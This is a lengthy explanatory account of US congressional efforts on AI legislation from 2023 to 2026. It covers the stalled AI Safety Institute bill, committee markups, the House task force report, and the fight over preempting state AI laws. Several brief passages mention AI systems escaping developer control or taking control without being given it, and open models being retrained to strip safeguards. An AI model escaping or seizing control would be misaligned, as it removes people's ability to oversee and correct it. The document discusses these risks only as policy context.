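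| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune, Klobuchar | Require reports and certification for high-stakes uses of AI | Senate Commerce, July 31, 2024: voice vote | None | None reported | Died |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Remove the platforms' legal shield for generative AI | None | Cruz blocked unanimous consent, December 13, 2023 | None | Died |

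### One objection on the Senate floor

On December 13, 2023, a week after the last Insight Forum, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act by unanimous consent, the fastest route. Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected (Washington Examiner, *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz*, 2023), and the bill went no further.

*Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, presented the bill as protection for consumers against harmful AI content. The bill had opponents on both the left and the right. According to Akin's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the industry group Chamber of Progress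 signed a letter opposing it, arguing that it would threaten free expression and innovation. Senator Ted Cruz stopped the bill, which surprised Techdirt, whose *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* called the text so poorly drafted that it would "make a mess of the entire internet".

The bill was about lawsuits and had little to do with catastrophic risk. But it was the only AI proposal from Blumenthal and Hawley to reach the Senate floor in that Congress, and one of Hawley's fellow Republicans blocked it.

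### What House Republican leaders ruled out

In June 2024, a month after the Senate roadmap, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, met with Republican committee chairs and other members to discuss AI. According to a person in the room, whom Axios (2024) did not name, they agreed not to support bills that did any of the following:

- set up agencies
- establish licensing requirements
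- spend money on research and development
- "unleash" trial lawyers on developers
- favor one technology over another
- create "burdens on new developers".

The list comes from a single anonymous source, but Speaker Johnson had said publicly the month before that too much regulation would stifle innovation and competition. If the list is accurate, it excluded nearly everything Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, from the oversight body to the lawsuits, as well as the $32 billion a year the four senators had asked for. In that case, a licensing bill could not have passed the House even if it had passed the Senate.

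Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who led the House task force on AI with Jay Obernolte, said he was surprised at how unfamiliar Scalise was with the task force's work. But Young said he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime." He added that everything that could advance in the Senate that year was in line with those views. His spokesperson called the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act "base hits" that could pass because they did not authorize new funds.

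Blumenthal said the same month that he and Hawley would probably introduce their framework, including licensing, as a bill within a couple of months. They had been talking to IBM, which opposed licensing, about how regulation might work. They did not introduce the bill before the Congress ended.

### Three months of postponed markups

Even the base hits had to wait. The Senate Commerce Committee repeatedly postponed or cancelled the sessions at which it might have taken up AI bills, or the other business ahead of them:

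- May 1: Cantwell put off a session on AI, telecommunications and radio spectrum because of a bill to renew the Federal Aviation Administration.
- May 16: She pulled a session on telecommunications and social media because too many members had other commitments, according to her spokesperson.
- May 22: Sources had told Axios (2024) that the committee would vote on several AI bills that day, but it never formally announced the session.
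- June 12: Cantwell moved a session on her spectrum bill to June 18, so that members could read changes she had just agreed with the Defense Department.
- June 18: She cancelled that session the night before. Roll Call's *Senate spectrum bill markup scrapped over partisan differences* (2024) reported that Cruz objected to billions of dollars in subsidies that the bill would have financed.

The spectrum bill covered radio frequency auctions, and Cruz and Thune had a rival bill. Young told Axios (2024) that the spectrum negotiations had delayed his AI bills. A Senate aide said that Republicans were "throwing sand in the gears". Cruz answered that the chair controls the markup, and he and fellow Republicans Ted Budd and J.D. Vance also blamed Schumer. Schumer's spokesperson said that the senator wanted the AI bills out of committee as quickly as possible.

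Young's explanation is the most convincing, since he sponsored two of the bills and, as a Republican, had no reason to protect Cantwell. A dispute unrelated to AI therefore caused most of the delay to the AI bills. By the time the committee voted on them, the Senate was about to leave for its August recess, and little time remained before the election.

### The session of July 31

DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reports that the committee approved ten AI measures on July 31. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) recorded voice votes on all the AI bills except the CREATE AI Act, which passed 19 to 7. A voice vote leaves no record of who was opposed. Besides the bills in the table, members approved the VET AI Act, introduced by John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. It would have directed NIST to write guidelines for outside evaluators who check how companies develop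 and test their AI systems.

Senators of both parties sponsored the two most important bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act had seven sponsors, three of them Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024), the Thune-Klobuchar bill, had four sponsors from each party by December. Senator John Thune welcomed the committee vote and said that the country should "identify some basic rules of the road" while limiting government intervention, according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

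Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. Axios (2024) described the most ambitious, which would have replaced the whole text of the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have put a ten-year ban on rules based on Biden's executive order and required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. No other senator cosponsored it. Axios (2024) reported that it failed along with several others, including one to get rid of the order.

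Explaining his opposition, Cruz said that the "existential dangers are all theoretical", according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, and that companies exaggerated them in order to be regulated. He also warned that Congress would help China by handicapping the American industry. He objected to the institute itself, saying the bill would create "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and large technology companies, MeriTalk reported.

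The bill gave the institute limited power. The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) defined the institute's mission as helping companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute could use only public information or information that companies chose to provide, and the text ruled out any new enforcement authority.

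The better argument behind Cruz's rhetoric was that a voluntary standard can become binding later if agencies write it into contracts, courts use it to decide whether a company was careless, or a later law refers to it. The Thune-Klobuchar bill, which the committee approved that day, would have made certain Commerce Department standards compulsory. Opponents of such rules therefore had some reason to oppose the body that would do the technical work behind them. But this is an argument against measuring the risks at all, and Cruz could not know that they were only theoretical unless somebody measured them.

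### How the institute bill changed

The bill that Cantwell introduced in April listed research into "system and model safety" and regular evaluations of capabilities among the institute's functions. The committee's text omitted both and replaced "safe development" with "reliable and secure development". The list of functions no longer included the word "safety", though the institute's name still did. The committee also removed the institute's task of developing ways for agencies to track harmful incidents.

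The committee came closest to addressing Amodei's concerns with a separate program of testbeds, which NIST and the Energy Department would have run together. The agencies were to prioritize security vulnerabilities, including a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also had to consider whether their tests applied to models trained on biological sequences that might help someone create a pandemic. Developers could volunteer their models for testing, but the bill did not require anyone to disclose anything, and the program would have ended after seven years.

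One of Cruz's amendments to the bill, which would have established a testing body, did succeed. It would have required the president to forbid agencies to promote a list of ideas, such as the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. The list also included the ideas that AI should be designed to prevent unequal effects on protected groups and that developers should assess such effects before deployment. Civil rights groups had been asking for those assessments, so the bill's natural supporters on the left would have wanted to remove the amendment.

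The committee's text also required yearly audits of "temporary fellows", people who would work for agencies under the act without being federal employees. The audits had to identify who paid the fellows. This requirement may have been a response to the controversy over fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, although those fellows worked in Congress as well as in agencies.

### The House Science Committee

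On September 11, the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills by voice vote. Its Republican chair, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, recommended them to his party because "they don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements," according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills*. The committee's published list includes bills on AI education, advice for small businesses and the national research resource. Another bill, directly relevant to engineered pathogens, supports nucleic acid screening, which checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

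The House version of the institute bill, H.R. 9497, was narrower than the Senate's. A Republican spokesperson for the committee called it "stripped down" because it would have authorized only a center and a consortium of interested organizations, with no testbeds or prizes. It would also have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill but thought the new name could cause confusion at home and abroad.

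The members argued longest about the $10 million the bill would have authorized. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, said that Britain and Canada were spending millions more on their own institutes, and she offered an amendment to remove the figure so that Congress could provide more. Lucas replied that $10 million was double what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year. His comparison is hard to reconcile with the budget of the institute, which had received $10 million from Congress in March and another $10 million from a one-time technology fund in July. Stevens said that "the point had to be made" and withdrew her amendment.

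The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as endorsing the bill, along with two safety groups, the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Two weeks later, the committee approved a bill on AI incidents. Axios (2024) reported that it would direct NIST to support the reporting and tracking of AI failures, again on a voluntary basis. Obernolte, a cosponsor, promised to fight for time on the House floor.

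### The talks between Schumer and Johnson

None of these bills had much chance of a separate vote in both chambers before January, so their sponsors looked for a must-pass bill to attach them to. The defense act was the obvious choice, but the AI provisions in its House and Senate versions, listed in Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), deal with military staff, pilot projects, computing and intelligence. Neither version included the institute or the research resource, so party leaders would have to add them in the final negotiations.

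Schumer and Johnson spent the autumn discussing such an addition. In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations wrote to Congress in support of a statute for the institute. On election day, November 5, Axios (2024) reported that the talks were going well and might produce a package of research bills. By then, the two leaders had postponed work on bias, disinformation, copyright and job losses until the following year. Axios also suggested that Schumer might put his own package to a vote if the talks failed, to draw attention to Republican inaction.

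The institute was politically harder for Republicans to support than research grants were. In July, their party had adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order". Biden's administration had created the institute alongside that order and assigned it part of the order's work. A Republican who voted to make the institute permanent could be accused of saving part of what the party had promised to abolish.

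### After the election

Trump won the presidency, and Republicans won the Senate and were about to keep the House. Congress had 24 legislative days left, and Axios reported that Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they controlled both chambers. The Democrats' priority was to confirm Biden's judicial nominees while they still could.

Supporters of the institute kept pushing for it. Obernolte said he was "highly confident that at least part of it will be able to move", according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Rounds cosponsored the Senate bill, arguing that the government could not afford for every agency to hire its own AI experts and that a group at NIST could serve everyone. In a November 21 letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), 11 groups urged the leaders of both chambers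 to act on AI in the last weeks of the Congress.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House task force, was less hopeful. He said Republicans would not support anything that might spend money or look like regulation. "If it doesn't come with more money, it's just noise," he said of the bills. He had a point about the institute's budget, but a statute would still have made the institute harder for the next administration to close or redirect.

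The talks had reportedly collapsed by the first week of December. On December 7, negotiators published the final text of the defense act without the AI package. According to Axios, a few Republican senators, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz regarded them as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. Young said nobody had ever offered "a substantive objection" to the institute bill. He planned to reintroduce it and was "happy to call it something else".

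According to the Congressional Record (2024), Schumer told the Senate on December 10 that he and Johnson had agreed that the committees should keep working toward AI legislation before the end of the year. He said they had felt "quite good about that" until Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the elections. He thanked Young and Rounds, blamed a "handful" of others, and said that he and Johnson were still talking.

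Schumer's account is probably right about the timing, but it omits some of the causes. Cruz had opposed the institute since at least July, and House leaders had ruled out new agencies and research spending in June. The election made it easier for Republicans to refuse, since they no longer needed Democratic votes to control what happened next. It also ended the chance that Kamala Harris would become president and keep Biden's order in force, which would have given Republicans a reason to bargain over its terms.

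Schumer still controlled the Senate floor until January and could have tried to overcome Cruz by calling a vote on one of the bills. Each bill would have taken days of debate and would still have had to pass the House. He used the time for nominations instead. In the same speech, he said he had begun the process of forcing votes on two nominees to the National Labor Relations Board.

### The defense act and the stopgap bills

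Congress passed the defense act on December 18, and Biden signed it five days later. The law firm Mintz, in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, noted that the act does not substantially regulate AI. Most of its AI provisions help the armed forces adopt the technology. They include courses for military personnel, a trial of AI in defense factories, another in biotechnology, and a working group with allied countries. Axios also mentioned an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency.

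One provision of the act directed a council of Pentagon officials to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary gained access to them, and to develop strategies to prevent that. The provision followed the same reasoning as the national security part of the Senate roadmap. The act did not require developers to test models before releasing them.

The 118th Congress had already passed some AI provisions in the previous year's defense act, though Mintz described these new provisions as its first, and likely its only ones. Neither act set general rules for AI companies.

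The last chance for the AI bills was a stopgap spending bill to keep the government open. The first version, published on December 17, included limits on American investment in Chinese technology and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes, according to Axios. It did not include the other AI bills that sponsors had fought for. Two days later, House Republicans replaced it with a second version, which Trump supported. Axios reported that this version also dropped the deepfake bill and the China measures. The House rejected it the same day, and the stopgap law that Congress eventually passed did not restore those provisions.

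On December 18, Cantwell filed the formal reports on the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Thune-Klobuchar bill, four and a half months after her committee had approved them. Both bills went on the Senate calendar and expired when the Congress ended two weeks later. Republicans had already chosen Thune as the next Senate majority leader, a position that would let him decide which bills came to the floor from January.

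### What became of the institute

The institute survived Trump's repeal of Biden's order. In 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that did not require a vote in Congress. Like the name in the House bill, the new name dropped the word "safety".

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Young's office, the bill would authorize CAISI, still part of NIST, to promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that the center would also work with industry on benchmarks and transparency guidelines. The Commerce Department had announced the institute more than two years earlier, and its supporters were still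 asking Congress to recognize it.

Cruz became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025 and tried that year to add a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. A few determined senators had been enough to keep the institute out of the defense act, but Cruz needed a majority to override the states.

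### The TikTok law

The same Congress could act quickly against a technology company. In April 2024, it passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app, TikTok, or see it banned in the United States. The House Energy and Commerce Committee held a closed session on March 7 titled "Legislation to Protect American Data and National Security from Foreign Adversaries", according to Axios (2024), and unanimously approved the bill the same day. Leaders later attached the measure to an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which Biden signed on April 24, about seven weeks after the committee vote.

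The main fear about TikTok was that the Chinese government might use it to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. That was largely a forecast, like Amodei's warning about biological attacks, so the TikTok case counts against the view that Congress acts only when it can see victims. But members heard about the threat in a classified session, which carries more weight with them than a company's testimony about its own products.

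The TikTok bill also put the burden on a single Chinese-owned company, whose American competitors stood to gain. A bill on frontier AI would have put the burden on American companies, which many of the same members wanted to see ahead of China. Rivalry with China was therefore an argument against a frontier AI bill, even though it had been a reason to pass the TikTok bill.

The legal duty was also simple. ByteDance had to sell TikTok by a deadline, and anyone could tell whether it had. Congress did not have to define a dangerous capability, wait for a scientific test or pay for a new agency. Supporters could also attach the measure to the aid package, which the president and the leaders of both parties in the Senate badly wanted to pass.

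### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored, is an even closer comparison because it passed the same committee on the same day as the institute bill. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

On December 3, 2024, the Senate took the bill from the Commerce Committee by unanimous consent and passed it by voice vote, according to the legislative database LegiPlex, even though the committee had not yet filed its report. Leaders could have used the same shortcut for the institute if Cruz and his allies had let them, so Cantwell's late reports on the other AI bills were not the real obstacle.

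Congress dropped the bill from the stopgap law that month, but its sponsors reintroduced it in the new Congress, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. As of February 2026, it was the only one of the selected federal AI bills tracked by the law firm Steptoe (2026) to have become law.

Victims of faked images helped build support for legislation because they could describe what had happened to them, and few members wanted to defend the practice. But other bills on similar harms failed in the same Congress. The DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate by unanimous consent but never received a vote in the House. The Kids Online Safety Act had overwhelming support in the Senate, but its advocates could not get it into the stopgap bill because House leaders wanted a different approach.

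The TAKE IT DOWN Act differed from the other AI bills most clearly in its sponsor, Cruz, the senator most likely to object to one. It created no agency, did not build on Biden's actions, and placed duties on people who publish images and the platforms that host them. It did not restrict which models companies could train or release.

The institute bill required even less of companies. It had sponsors in both parties, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft supported it. But the lack of a testing body had not harmed any voters, Republicans had promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute, and Cruz had nothing to lose by letting the bill fail.

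## The House task force report of December 2024

On December 17, 2024, seven months after the Senate roadmap, a House task force published its report on AI. Its 24 members wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own fields and Congress to legislate in small steps. They proposed neither a license for frontier models nor a new agency to oversee them. They also recommended a study of state AI laws, but within five months House Republicans tried to suspend those laws for ten years.

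### Twelve members from each party

Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, created the task force on February 20, 2024. Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) noted that a year of forums and proposals had not produced a law. The task force's job was to write a report with principles and broad recommendations, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, not to draft legislation.

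The announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) put American leadership first. The task force was to explore how the country could stay ahead in AI "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate". Johnson and Jeffries each appointed 12 members from the committees with authority over parts of the subject. House committees normally give the majority party more seats, so the even split was a concession by the majority. Neither party could outvote the other, so a proposal that divided them was unlikely to survive.

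Jay Obernolte, the chair, holds a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. Ted Lieu, the co-chair, called himself a "recovering Computer Science major" and had led an earlier effort to regulate AI, which stalled. The other members ranged from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York progressive, to Michael Cloud, a conservative Texan. Seven of the 24 represented California, where several of the leading AI companies are based. In August 2024, two of them, the Democrats Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera, joined other California House members in urging Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic harm from large models. Support for binding rules on frontier models was therefore uncertain even among the task force's Democrats.

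Task force members met with more than 100 experts, according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), and consulted the committees that would have to write any legislation. While they worked, House Republican leaders reportedly agreed among themselves to oppose new agencies, licensing and research spending. The task force departed in part from that position by recommending continued federal support for AI research, but it proposed nothing that conflicted with the leaders' opposition to licensing.

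### Sixty-six findings and 89 recommendations

The *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* has 15 chapters. They cover government use of AI, federal preemption of state law, privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and work, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy, small business, agriculture, health care and financial services.

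Summaries of the report disagree about its length and the number of recommendations. The American National Standards Institute's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) gives 85 recommendations. The correct figure is 89, which the task force itself used in a passage quoted in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). Iyer and Hendrix put the length at 253 pages, while *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) puts it at 273, probably because it includes the pages before the main text.

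Seven principles guided the task force's recommendations: policymakers should ask whether an AI issue is really new, promote innovation, protect against risks and harms, help the government use AI, rely on sectoral regulation, take an incremental approach, and keep people at the center of policy.

The question about novelty comes first because existing law may already cover the problem. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a program made the decision, so a new statute on biased lending software might only duplicate or contradict the old one. Cloned voices are a harder case, because fraud was already illegal but AI made one form of it much cheaper to commit. Congress might need to give investigators more money there, or change a legal definition. Entirely new legislation would be needed only for problems that existing law does not address.

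### Regulation by sector

If most AI problems are familiar ones, the agencies that already deal with them are the obvious choice to regulate AI in their sectors. A single AI regulator would have to learn each field from the beginning. The law firm DLA Piper highlighted this sectoral approach in the title of its summary, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024).

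The task force wanted agencies to be better prepared for AI. Its chapter on civil rights recommended giving sectoral regulators the tools and expertise to deal with AI in their fields, and keeping people involved in highly consequential decisions. It also wanted financial regulators to learn more about AI. These recommendations partly answer the objection Senator Coons had raised with IBM in May 2023, that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, but they do not provide the funding needed for that expertise.

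A sectoral system has a more basic gap for general-purpose models. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that can interpret X-rays, assess loan applications and help an amateur make a pathogen. A hospital that uses it for diagnosis may have to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, and a bank that uses it for lending must obey the lending laws. Nobody sells pathogen design as a product, so no sectoral regulator would examine that ability before the release. Prosecutors could charge a person who used the chatbot to prepare an attack, but only after its release.

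Under the task force's first principle, Congress should be most willing to write new law where AI creates a new problem. Few AI problems are newer than a machine that gives expert help with a biological weapon to anyone who asks, or one that escapes its developer's control. But the fifth principle leaves AI problems to existing agencies, and the report does not propose an agency for problems that fall outside any sector.

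### Where the gravest risks appear

Agriculture and small business each have a chapter in the report, but none of its 15 chapters is devoted to catastrophic risk. The chapter on open and closed systems addresses engineered weapons most directly. In it, the task force asked Congress to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of AI's capabilities. The request placed no duty on the companies whose models might add to those threats.

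The national security chapter deals mainly with the armed forces. The members noted that America's adversaries were adopting AI for military purposes. They recommended congressional oversight of AI in national security, more training at the Defense Department, continued oversight of its policy on autonomous weapons, and international cooperation on military AI. Autonomous weapons can raise questions of human control, but a commander decides whether to give a weapon autonomy. Bengio and Russell had raised a different concern in the Senate, that AI systems would take control without anyone having decided to give it to them.

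The chapter on research, development and standards comes closest to addressing pre-deployment evaluation. The task force supported better methods for evaluating AI and wanted to keep the American approach to technical standards, in which industry leads and compliance is mostly voluntary. Any testing rule depends on good evaluation methods, so this work would also have been useful to supporters of licensing. But the members did not recommend requiring developers of frontier models to use the methods, or giving anyone the power to stop a release because of the results.

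The task force acknowledged that it had not fully explored several important issues. Insurance Journal's list of these issues includes international cooperation, supply chains, antitrust, critical infrastructure, environmental impact and law enforcement, but not loss of human control.

### Open and closed models

The chapter on open and closed systems addressed whether the government should restrict the release of model weights, a question Blumenthal and Hawley had left out of their framework.

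AI models can be open to different degrees. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access, publish the weights, or publish the training code and data as well. Publishing the weights matters most for safety because the developer then loses control of the model, as Amodei had told the Senate, and anyone who downloads it can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Open weights also have large benefits. A university can study a model's internal workings without the developer's permission, a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a startup can build on one without paying to train its own. The task force found that open models encourage innovation and competition, and that evidence for restricting them was so far limited. It recommended that Congress focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats and continue to monitor the risks.

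The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had reached much the same conclusion in July 2024. It advised the government to collect evidence on open-weight models and prepare to act if the risks grew, but not to restrict the models immediately. Both bodies considered marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. Restricting a model that adds no such danger would greatly hinder researchers without protecting anyone.

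The task force's reading of the evidence was defensible for the models of 2024. It is a weaker guide to later models because a release of weights cannot be undone. If regulators learned through monitoring that an open model was dangerous, they could only stop the next release.

The effect of this standard therefore depends on what counts as a "demonstrable" harm. If only an attack that has already happened counts, a restriction would come too late in the case of a pathogen. If a test showing that a model gives real help to an amateur is enough, Congress could act before the weights were public, but someone would have to run the test first. The task force did not specify what test result would justify a restriction, nor did it require developers to test for one. Romney's group had already proposed in April that low-risk models be released openly and that those that tested as dangerous be held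 back.

### The House and Senate reports compared

| | Senate roadmap (May 2024) | House task force (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | At least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense | Continued support for research, with no overall target |
| Catastrophic risk | A short part on safeguarding against AI risks; proposals on biological threats and artificial general intelligence | No chapter of its own; an assessment of weapons threats and monitoring of open models |
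| Mandatory testing of frontier models | A framework for deciding when to require it | No such requirement; better evaluation methods and standards |
| New authority over developers | No license or regulator | No license or regulator; more expertise for existing agencies |

The House report is about eight times as long as the Senate's and describes AI's effects on particular industries more fully, but it is more cautious about regulating frontier models. The senators had at least asked committees to work out when the law should require evaluation before deployment, and had raised the possibility of classifying the most dangerous systems. The task force preferred to rely on existing agencies, which left little room for either idea.

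The task force was realistic in not setting a spending target. Congress had not provided the emergency money that the senators wanted, and House Republican leaders opposed new research spending. But without a target, there was also no figure against which to judge Congress's later appropriations.

### Approval from business, and the case for small steps

In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the report and said that its findings closely matched the Chamber's own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". IBM had asked the Senate for a similar approach in May 2023, when its position was the exception among the witnesses. By the end of 2024, both chambers' reports were much closer to IBM's position than to Altman's proposal for a licensing agency.

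Academic computer scientists also approved of the report. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) commended the task force, like the senators before it, for saying the right things about the importance of research. It called the report a good step but not the last one.

Lieu, one of the chairs, described the report as only a first step, according to Campus Technology's *Congressional Task Force Releases Recommendations for AI Governance* (2025). He had said in February that AI policy would not be "an easy or quick or one-time task". The principle of incrementalism reflects the same idea. Because AI changes quickly, a law that tries to settle everything will soon be wrong. Narrow laws are easier to pass and amend.

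The advice to legislate in small steps is good for harms that arrive gradually. Congress can pass a law on faked sexual images, see how platforms respond and amend it. The approach works less well if the first serious failure is a disaster, and it works only if the small steps pass. Obernolte and Lieu had sponsored one such step, the bill to put the AI Safety Institute into law, but it died in December 2024, the same month the report came out.

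Johnson's emphasis shifted slightly over the year. In February he said AI could transform "our economy and our society". In the December 17 release, reproduced in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), the same sentence reads "our economy and national security". Trump took office a month later, and Kudrin and colleagues contrasted the task force's recommendations with the lighter regulation expected from the new administration. Much of the report was compatible with that approach, because a Republican Congress could take up research, standards and government use of AI without revisiting licensing.

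### From a study to a moratorium

The chapter on preemption related most directly to the next Congress's largest fight over AI. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The task force explained that Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not, and that it can override state law on one subject while leaving the rest alone. The members warned that the legal and policy questions were complex, and they recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI across sectors.

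In May 2025, without waiting for a study, House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Obernolte defended the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write a national standard. But the bill contained no such standard, so it would have imposed what the task force called a ceiling on state regulation with almost no federal rules in place.

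Supporters of a ban on state AI laws chose the tax bill because of Senate procedure. Under reconciliation, the Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority, which avoids a filibuster, but each provision must have more than an incidental effect on spending or revenue. A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on either, so Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition that states would have to refrain from regulating AI if they wanted federal broadband money.

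Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the moratorium in May, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders in June to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the pivotal senator. She had raised the concerns of Tennessee's musicians at the 2023 hearings, and her state had since passed a law against cloning their voices. Blackburn and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. She soon withdrew her support because she thought the exceptions were too weak, and she offered an amendment to strike the whole provision.

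On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because Cruz and others who wanted preemption voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear that they had lost. The vote does show that the Senate would not suspend state laws without getting something in return.

There were serious arguments for and against the moratorium on state AI laws. A startup with customers in every state might have to follow dozens of different definitions and reporting rules, which the largest companies can afford more easily. A few large states can also set policy for the whole country, because a developer will seldom build a separate model for California. On the other hand, state laws were nearly the only new AI rules Americans had. Catastrophic risks such as a pandemic would cross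 state borders, so a national rule makes more sense for them than a state one. But that is an argument for a federal law, and the moratorium would have removed the state laws without creating one.

### The defense bill and after

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard, and House leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the must-pass annual defense act. In early December, Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the act would not include it and said they would look for another way to pass it. The year before, a few Republican senators had kept the AI Safety Institute out of the same kind of bill.

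On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a legislative proposal on preemption. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on judges, on how much states wanted the funding, and on Congress.

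By then the dispute directly affected frontier models. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York enacted its own law on frontier models in December. Neither state created a license, but both imposed duties that Congress had discussed since 2023 but never enacted. A broad federal preemption law would have removed those duties.

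This gave companies that wanted to be rid of state laws a reason to accept federal duties in exchange, and it gave supporters of those duties something to trade. Obernolte's draft of June 2026 offered such a trade, combining rules on model safety with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption law, and the three leading proposals on frontier models would all have let stronger state laws stand.

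By then, several task force members were working on bills that went well beyond their report. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, presented the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte in July. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, helped write the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies.
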